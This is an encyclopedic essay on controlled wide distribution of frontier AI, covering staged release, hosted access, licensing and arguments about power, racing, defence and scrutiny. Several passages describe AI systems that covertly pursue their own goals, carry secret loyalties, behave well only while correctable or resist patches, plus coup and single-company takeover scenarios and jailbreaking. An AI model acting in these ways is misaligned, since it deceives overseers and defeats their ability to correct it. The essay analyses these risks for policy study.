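# Controlled Wide Distribution of Powerful AI as a Safety Policy

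## What is controlled wide distribution of AI?

Controlled wide distribution is an approach to releasing powerful artificial intelligence (AI) in which many people should eventually benefit from the most capable systems, but either the provider or the state keeps the power to limit, delay or withdraw access. The debate mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The commitments to broad benefit and to control conflict often enough that it is fair to ask whether they form a single policy.

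The second commitment depends on where a model's weights are. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. People use the model through an app, or connect their software to it through a programming interface (API), and receive only its answers. The provider can read requests, refuse some of them, change its rules and close accounts. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the provider can do none of this when people run their own copies.

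Hosted models may in practice be more widely distributed than downloadable ones. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which concerns what is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. A very large model can be free to download but useless to someone without the computers to run it, whereas a hosted app needs little more than a browser.

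Providers want to keep control because many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protection and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. Giving everyone this ability helps the thief, but withholding it deprives the engineer of a useful tool.

Open-weight release distributes a model freely and gives up the power to withdraw it. Secrecy keeps that control but gives up distribution, though the developer can still use the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses companies that use unreleased systems for their own most valuable tasks, such as automating AI research. A halt to development goes further and rules out building the system. A single scheme can combine several of these policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) combines controlled distribution with a halt. It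 proposes hosted access for the most capable systems, with identity checks, logging and revocation, and sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

### Four kinds of control

A provider or a government can restrict when people get access to a model, who gets access, or what the model will do for them. It can also make any of these depend on official permission. These controls are often used together, but they fail for different reasons.

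Staged release controls when people get access to a model, widening access in steps with a decision before each one. A developer may release larger and larger versions of a model, as OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, did with GPT-2 in 2019. Or it may give the same model to a few users before many, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 a year later. In both cases the restriction is meant to be temporary, so its value depends on what people do in the time before access widens.

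Under trusted access, vetted people or organisations get abilities that ordinary users do not. For example, the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the company thought the model was too powerful for the general public. This approach depends on the quality of the vetting and on whether the people who pass it keep their logins to themselves.

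Safeguards restrict functions: anyone may use the model, but it will not do everything. Some sit inside the model, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. Others sit around it, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. An early case is the facial recognition in Google's Cloud Vision service, which works only on a particular set of celebrities, as Toby Shevlane noted in *Structured Access* (2022). A customer cannot use it to put names to strangers in the street. (Google also limited who could use the feature at all, so it combined a control on functions with one on people.)

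Licensing requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model, or a customer to get it before receiving one. It is separate from a product's terms of use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) presents licensing as one option for overseeing frontier models. The United States had something close to it in June 2026, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. About 20 partners received the model before the Commerce Department cleared a broad release some weeks later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Although the arrangement began as a request, it worked much like a licence for companies waiting for access.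 Altman's memo called it "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### GPT-2: release in steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that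 withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

In May, OpenAI named the procedure "staged release". It was meant to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the model sizes and release months, and Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

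| Step in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while the larger ones stayed back |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, and useful applications such as code completion |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

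(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In the meantime, four research institutions worked with OpenAI on the models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two largest. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to go ahead with the release. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) and showed that it could generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector for machine-written text, which caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. In August, however, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.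 The detector was still well short of that when OpenAI released the last version at the end of the nine months.

Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing it, mostly with little technical skill, but no working code. They acknowledged that this method would miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups.

Reactions outside OpenAI were mixed from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers as largely negative, with many calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for headlines. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, made a better objection in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that large language models were the best tools for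 spotting text written by such models, so withholding them delayed countermeasures more than it delayed imitators. Others did replicate GPT-2 quickly, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. None of those groups had published a full-size model by then, which is some evidence that several developers can all hold back for half a year, at least when nobody stands to earn much by publishing.

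OpenAI has since given two accounts of the GPT-2 release. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. A year later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any cognitive task) to arrive in a sudden leap. Its current principle, iterative deployment, is to release systems, learn from their use and adjust. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, rejected the second account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports his view that OpenAI released the model incrementally, shared lessons at each step, and was not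 motivated by a belief in sudden leaps.

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, since the stated fears were fake news and spam. But Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need past examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was generating one. He was describing practice for a later, more dangerous system, though one can practise without expecting a leap in capability. The lack of misuse settles little, because it is consistent with both a model that was never very dangerous and a delay that did some good.

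### GPT-3: the weights stay home

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, a far more capable successor to GPT-2. Instead, on 11 June 2020, it opened an API in a private beta, a trial for selected customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would pay for research. Few organisations could run such large models themselves, so an API would make them available to smaller firms. The company could also respond to misuse, because it could change access to a hosted model but could not recall a published one.

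Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how open-ended it was. A tool that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt raised more concern than one with a narrow task. OpenAI said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. Tens of thousands of outside researchers applied for academic access, but the programme began with a very small number. OpenAI promised to broaden access over time.

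OpenAI says the approach worked. After about two years of running the API, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which it could hardly have learned without watching real users. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI added that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the model weights on their own machines. That argument is sound, but the claim of success is harder to check because OpenAI earns money from hosting and the claim covers only the misuse that somebody noticed.

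### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane supplied the theory for what OpenAI had begun to do. He defined structured access as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system, and divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and the developer can build them into the software or into procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining or copying the model. The developer needs both kinds, because a user who could download the model could remove a rule against, say, medical diagnosis.

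Shevlane's central argument is that a model is both information and a tool. If a developer publishes only part of the information, he argues, no amount will be enough for users to do good but too little for them to do harm. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers could be offensive. They published the model without the code it needed to produce text, so users had either a useless file or, once they found substitute code online, the full chatbot. Hosting avoids this by letting people use the tool while the provider keeps the file. Shevlane therefore did not count GPT-2's release as structured access. OpenAI had only chosen which information to disclose, and the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

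Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connected the idea to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. A provider that can withdraw access has a way around this dilemma. But the provider may not be the right party to hold that power, and other writers had already proposed alternatives. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

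*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing an AI system into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted through an app, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and other components published too. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. At several levels, the developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Controlled wide distribution falls in the middle of this range, but a system may not stay there. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

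### Four questions of coherence

A policy with two commitments is coherent if both can be met at once and if the controls achieve the purpose that justifies them. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Are the aims compatible? The answer turns on what wide distribution is for. If it is meant to spread benefits, a restricted public model can do much of the job. If it is meant to stop a few organisations from gathering too much power, the withheld part may be the part that counts. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) presses this point: people with full access to a model have enormous advantages over people who get only a "safe" interface. Shevlane's answer is that a free download gives each user the freedom to use a technology and no say in how others use it, so that sharing power takes institutions that govern access.

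2. Do the controls separate harmful from harmless use? Holding back GPT-2's larger versions did not, because it denied good writing to novelists and spammers alike. A later control has to do better than that and cost attackers more than it costs defenders.

3. Do they last long enough to matter? The relevant span is the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. It ends early if the weights leak, or if another developer, such as DeepSeek in China, offers a comparable model for download. Length alone is no use either if, as with the detection of GPT-2's text, the defence is not ready when the time runs out. And lessons from one release carry over only if the next system resembles it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between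 them, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description.

4. Do they address the harms they are said to address? Restrictions on customers are aimed at customers who would misuse a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a different danger, in which a company sets a system that covertly pursues goals of its own to work on AI research, inside the company and before any release. Vetting the public does nothing about that.

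## Why might wide access to powerful AI make people safer?

People often defend wide access to AI as fair or good for economic growth, but some also defend it as a safety measure. They give four main arguments: wide access keeps any one group from gaining overwhelming power, gives defenders the tools that attackers will have, reveals faults while developers can still fix them, and lets outsiders correct developers' mistakes. These arguments call for different kinds of access. A hospital can look for security holes in its own network with a model that runs on a provider's computers, but this kind of access does little to address fears about the provider's own power.

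### The balance of power

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made the argument about power when they announced OpenAI in December 2015, telling the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread. Altman promised that everyone would be able to use OpenAI's work, not just a company like Google. Levy asked whether this would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that the good majority of people already keep the bad minority in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could counteract a single dominant AI if Dr. Evil got hold of it. In remarks that Elektor Magazine reprinted, Musk said he hoped AI would become an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps are.

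Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Powerful AI gives whoever controls it a large advantage over everyone else.
2. If one company, state or clique has far more of it than anyone else, nobody can stop that group from abusing its position or put things right if its AI goes wrong.
3. If many people have AI of similar strength, they can check one another, and most will use it to protect themselves.
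4. So wide distribution is safer than concentration.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could gain such power. Anyone seizing a state has always needed the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that others come to rely on. A small group could also have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Wide access directly addresses sole use, but it does nothing about secret loyalties and might spread them, since all of a corrupted model's customers would depend on it.

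Power can also concentrate because of costs and incentives, without anyone plotting to seize it, as Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities whose research made such models possible can hardly get access to the best of them. A few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what. He contrasts this with the internet, whose designers kept its protocols open to anyone although telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to want them closed. The comparison shows how much invention can follow from open infrastructure, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which a protocol for passing messages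 between computers does not do.

### Racing and loss of control

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted and attacked Altman's answer to Levy. He imagined the elites of the 1920s worrying that one country might monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, though it usually explodes during assembly, and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are in ruins within a week.

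Alexander's underlying argument is about a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident in it, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Working carelessly is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if she starts well ahead, and she loses that lead if she publishes what she knows. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Alexander found Dr. Evil almost comforting by comparison, because a villain who can use a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) has at least managed to control it.

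He openly assumed that AI would go very quickly from well below human ability to well above it (a "hard takeoff") and that the resulting system would be very hard to control. He granted that if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable, the world would probably have many roughly equal AIs, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. Progress since then has looked more like the slow case. GPT-2's successors improved over several years, with a number of companies close together in ability. But that record doesn't show what will happen once AI systems do most of the research, and it gives no reason to think powerful AI will be easier to control than he assumed.

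Alexander also thought the fear of monopoly was overdone. He noted that people once expected Microsoft to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and that a government can break up a company that grows too strong. Relying on the government to do this assumes it is neutral, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power.

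A more cautious version comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and ideas promptly. He thought this might keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, but might also bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrives. In a close race, a developer may lose its lead by taking any precaution that slows it down or weakens its system. For example, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months on a safety test and still finish first, but a developer two weeks ahead cannot. Bostrom wrote that the choice between openness and secrecy may depend on whether one aims to benefit people alive now or all future generations, and that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good either way.

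Both men were writing about published research and code. Hosted access gives Dr. Amoral answers instead of plans, so it escapes much of this objection. (A rival can still learn something by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation.)

Fear of concentrated power can start a race even if nobody publishes anything. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports an interview in which the podcaster Raj Shamani asked Altman why so many of OpenAI's early leaders had left to start competing companies. Altman replied that, with so much at stake, many people trust only themselves to build this technology. He said they think a rival's approach is bad and so cannot let power concentrate in that rival's hands. OpenAI, too, began partly as a counterweight to Google. Each of these attempts to prevent a monopoly added a competitor,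 which helps balance power but also shortens the leads that Bostrom thought caution depended on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the AI race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) says he changed his mind because the race is largely happening anyway. He expects rivals to go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces, and thinks a serious slowdown would take international coordination. If he is right, secrecy gives a developer little extra time to be careful.

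A bolder reply is that it would be safer for one person or a small group to command an obedient superintelligence. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of force, but an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons has no such limit. If millions of people have such an AI, somebody will eventually use it to cause enormous destruction, and nobody can prepare a defence against every weapon that does not yet exist. Keeping everyone safe would require someone to watch everyone, and the watcher would then have the power that distribution was meant to prevent. On this view, a sole ruler might well behave better than past despots, because greed, fear of rivals and bad information caused much of their cruelty, and a secure ruler with an honest AI adviser would have less of all three.

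The point about surveillance is a serious problem for anyone who would release the weights of such a system. The hope about the ruler is much weaker. Nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so there is no case to judge it by, and other people could not correct a bad choice. The ruler would also have to win the position first, and this side of the debate admits that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. The reasoning also applies only to very advanced AI, so it does not rule out wide use of models that cannot improve themselves or easily produce new weapons.

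### Who has the power when a company hosts the model?

Hosted access lets people do things they could not do before. For example, a shopkeeper can write her own software, and a student can have a tutor at midnight. But the provider sets the price and the rules, and people cannot use a model to hold its provider in check if the provider can switch it off.

Konwinski gives the example of a 2026 Anthropic policy that allowed the company to silently degrade some of its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that it was altering the model's behaviour without telling people. Konwinski criticises Anthropic for assuming the decision was its to make. People running their own copy of a model would not be exposed to such a policy. The reversal shows that users can challenge these policies when they find out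 about them, but policies they never discover are harder to address.

Customers may also be using an older model than the provider's own staff. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects company leaders to want a longer gap as their systems become able to automate research. During that gap, only the provider can use the stronger system, however many customers it has.

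Competition between AI providers gives customers some protection against high prices and arbitrary refusals, because they can switch. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that several closed providers are much less risky than one, and that open-weight models further reduce the danger of monopoly. He also thinks that switching between language models takes almost no money or effort, unlike switching operating systems. But switching doesn't help if every provider withholds the same ability, or if a government tells them all whom they may serve.

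OpenAI has said it wants the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), access to it and its governance to be widely shared. A company could share one of these without the others, for example by giving away the medicines its AI discovers without letting anyone else use the AI, or by selling access to millions of people without giving them any say in how the AI behaves. Some critics of OpenAI would share the benefits immediately but hold back access until the most dangerous period is over, because they fear that an early AGI could be enough to overpower the rest of the world.

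Altman seems to recognise that selling access does not settle who governs AI. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees in October 2026 about three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes them. The first is an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with audits before release. The second is a research consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would supply frontier models to participating countries. In the third, a single company builds AI that improves itself and then uses its economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Altman called the third terrible, but reportedly also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. The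 first two would rely on international institutions to limit the power of individual companies, and neither depends on how many people have a subscription.

### Altman's limits on competition

Altman still fears concentrated power, as he did in 2015. In August 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reported his concern that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. He thought this could happen if people who feared AI escaping human control traded "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley also pointed out that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed, though the company released two open-weight models in 2025. In a post of 14 September, quoted in part by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman warned both that humans could lose control of the future to AI and that power could become concentrated in a single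 person or company.

Altman's fullest recent statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and published on 30 November 2026. They still value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they now propose limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor their models. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman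 admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

The reason for the limits weakens Altman's 2015 argument, which relied on many AIs to contain the bad ones. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that has the goals its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If nobody can control such a system, giving one to everybody does not help. Alexander made much the same objection in the week OpenAI was founded.

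Competition also makes limits harder to adopt, since a company that stops at a threshold may lose to one that does not. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a significant competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They want common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They also say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but do not propose a body to make or enforce that decision. The power they want to spread would go to competing companies, and users would still depend on those companies for access.

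### More defenders than attackers

One argument for wide access is that it would strengthen defence. Most people and organisations want to protect themselves, and since attackers will get capable AI sooner or later, defenders need tools at least as good. Each defender also has its own systems to secure, and a central authority could hardly secure them all. The surest way to equip every defender is therefore to give everyone access.

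Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church therefore had to control the presses. Martin Luther later used them to break the Church's monopoly. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he thinks people from such countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. The printing example shows that authorities may call a technology dangerous when it is mainly dangerous to them. It does not show that they are always wrong, and AI might be able to plan an attack on a power station, which a printing press could not do.

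How much the numbers matter depends on whether attack or defence is easier in a given field. Naam expects defence to win in software in the long run, but he thinks intrusions will get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. This gives some support to letting defenders go first, since simultaneous access would favour whichever side moves faster. He also says that many current attacks don't involve open-weight models and come instead from people who jailbreak closed commercial models (trick them into bypassing their safeguards), which is a good reason not to treat hosting as a guarantee of safety. Naam says he would change his mind about wide distribution if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

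In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more selective version called defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as those that make software more secure or stop diseases from spreading. He also wants to keep them decentralised, so that people's protection does not depend on trusting a central authority. This is mostly a policy about what to build, and frontier models fit it poorly because so many of their abilities can help both attackers and defenders.

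Unlike the argument about power, this argument can work quite well with hosted access. A hospital's security team needs the model to find security holes, and it matters little whose computers it runs on. The provider can also watch for attackers among its customers. However, the team depends on the provider's judgement. If the model refuses to examine a suspicious program because the request looks like hacking, the team needs access to another model.

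### Learning from use

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment because a developer cannot predict everything that millions of people will do with a model. Early systems are weak enough that their failures do limited harm, and each release shows the developer what to fix and gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to adjust. As Altman told the podcaster David Senra, "Society and the model will evolve together." OpenAI therefore considers a series of small steps safer than years of secret work followed by one enormous step.

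Some evidence supports the part about foresight, including the unexpected kinds of misuse that OpenAI saw on its early API. According to Wheatley, Altman also told Senra that he had misjudged how quickly society and the economy would change after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and that adaptation would take longer than he first thought. OpenAI therefore learned something from real use that even its head had not predicted. But slow adaptation is also a problem for iterative deployment, because institutions gain little from gradual release if the next model arrives before they have dealt with the last.

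The main objection is that some failures cannot be fixed afterwards. Alexander observed that when Google Maps sends drivers somewhere absurd, Google patches the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Good behaviour in a weak system also would not guarantee good behaviour in a strong one, which has many more options. Kokotajlo distinguishes between faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them and faults that do not. Public use is a poor way to find a model that behaves well only while people can still correct it, though it is a good way to find one that gives bad medical advice.

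Release may also do less to smooth progress than OpenAI expects. If a company's AI begins to speed up the company's own research, abilities could jump inside the company regardless of what the public has been using. Critics also suspect that the theory is convenient, because it lets a company call the exciting and profitable work of building stronger models a safety measure, when researchers could learn a great deal about how models work by studying the ones they already have. That suspicion does not refute the argument, since a profitable policy can also be safe, but it is a reason to look for cases where a company learned something from a release and then delayed the next.

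Learning from use also gives a developer a reason to host its model, since it cannot correct the copies that people have downloaded.

### Outside scrutiny

Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. A small team inside a company shares assumptions and has an interest in believing that its product is safe. If a mistake could be catastrophic, people outside the company should be able to look for it too, which requires access to the models and information about them.

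Kokotajlo thinks that by default only a few dozen people would be working on whether the newest AI systems could be trusted, and that company leaders and a few people in the US government would decide which warnings to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued, and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments over AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety arguments and studying the models. The figure is a guess, but with only a few dozen people doing this work by default, it is hard to dispute that openness would increase the effort.

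This is the least contested of the four arguments. Although Bostrom worried about racing, he thought it desirable for outsiders to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. The usual objection is that information useful to critics is also useful to rivals and attackers. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and governments exaggerate the harm. He argues that China's government will probably find out anyway through spying and hacking, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did.

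Ordinary wide access provides only part of this scrutiny. Millions of users will notice strange answers, but they cannot see how the developer trained the model or test unreleased versions. Konwinski therefore wants a public research commons with top scientists, state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

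### Public knowledge without public weights

Kokotajlo says he used to think about openness too simply, as a single scale from total secrecy to publishing a model's weights and code. Bostrom had already described it as having many dimensions, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Kokotajlo now thinks the public should know what the newest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them. He also thinks scientists should be able to study the systems, but that terrorists should not have the weights.

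He proposes several commitments for companies, which governments could also make compulsory. Once its systems reached a certain level, a company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored API access to every model it was still using internally, to look for faults and do alignment research. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned explanation of why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and let its employees criticise the document openly.

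The proposal would provide almost all the scrutiny that the argument about scrutiny calls for, and it avoids most of Alexander's objection because a careless rival would not get the model itself. It also shortens the period in which a company can secretly use a system far ahead of anyone else's. The number of researchers is its biggest difficulty, because ten thousand people would be using models that might be too dangerous to sell, and the monitoring would have to catch the few who meant harm or had lost control of their passwords.

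It does less for the balance of power. Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, though with many more voices in the discussion, and he is not confident in the details. A commenter on his essay objected that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals will hold the power afterwards, however much the public knows. Kokotajlo claims only that a small group is less likely to get away with seizing power if the rest of society knows what it is building.

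## When does wide access add to the danger?

Altman's original case for wide access was that the good majority of people would keep the bad minority in check. That works when the majority can prevent the damage or repair it. Honest programmers with a good tool may fix a flaw in a program before a thief finds it, but biologists cannot recall a virus once somebody has released it. The danger therefore depends on what kind of attack a model helps with, how much it helps, and how many people try.

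### Attack and defence

Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. They often measure it by comparing what each side must spend. If an invader needs $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, defenders have the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. Their question applies to AI because a tool that finds software flaws cheaply has much the same effect as hiring more people to look for them.

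In one model of hacking, greater investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that defenders missed. If each side finds two, attackers have 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 when each side finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten, because defenders have fixed everything. A tool that takes both sides from two flaws to five therefore makes the program less safe, although a much better version would make it safer. If only defenders improve, finding eight flaws while attackers still find two, the average drops to 0.4.

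Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. But flaws must also be fixed once they are found, and a hospital that never installs updates gains nothing from somebody else's discovery.

Software still gives defenders unusual advantages, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and most users receive it automatically over the internet. Few other fields have all these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Criminals have also used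 AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploits people's trust in familiar voices, which few would want to give up.

Some pathogens are especially hard to defend against. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example, and people can know how to make a virus without knowing how to stop it. Where scientists can develop a treatment quickly, publishing research on a pathogen may help defenders more than attackers. But in the software model, defenders eventually find and close every gap, and this has no obvious equivalent for a new virus. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

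Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that new knowledge most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. A state weapons laboratory may not need the help, and a person with no relevant skills cannot use it. They call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". They were writing about published research, and a chatbot may widen the zone to include less skilled people, because it can explain a difficult paper to someone who could not have followed it alone.

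### One user is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom starts from a thought experiment much like Alexander's bomb made of car parts. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Nearly everybody would leave the discovery alone, but in a population of billions, a few people would use it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. If hundreds of people each destroyed a city, everyone else's restraint would not prevent the destruction. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

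Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing it and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as one that kills 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade.

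The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how far its effects spread. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were a small, bulky nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one team would be enough to end it.

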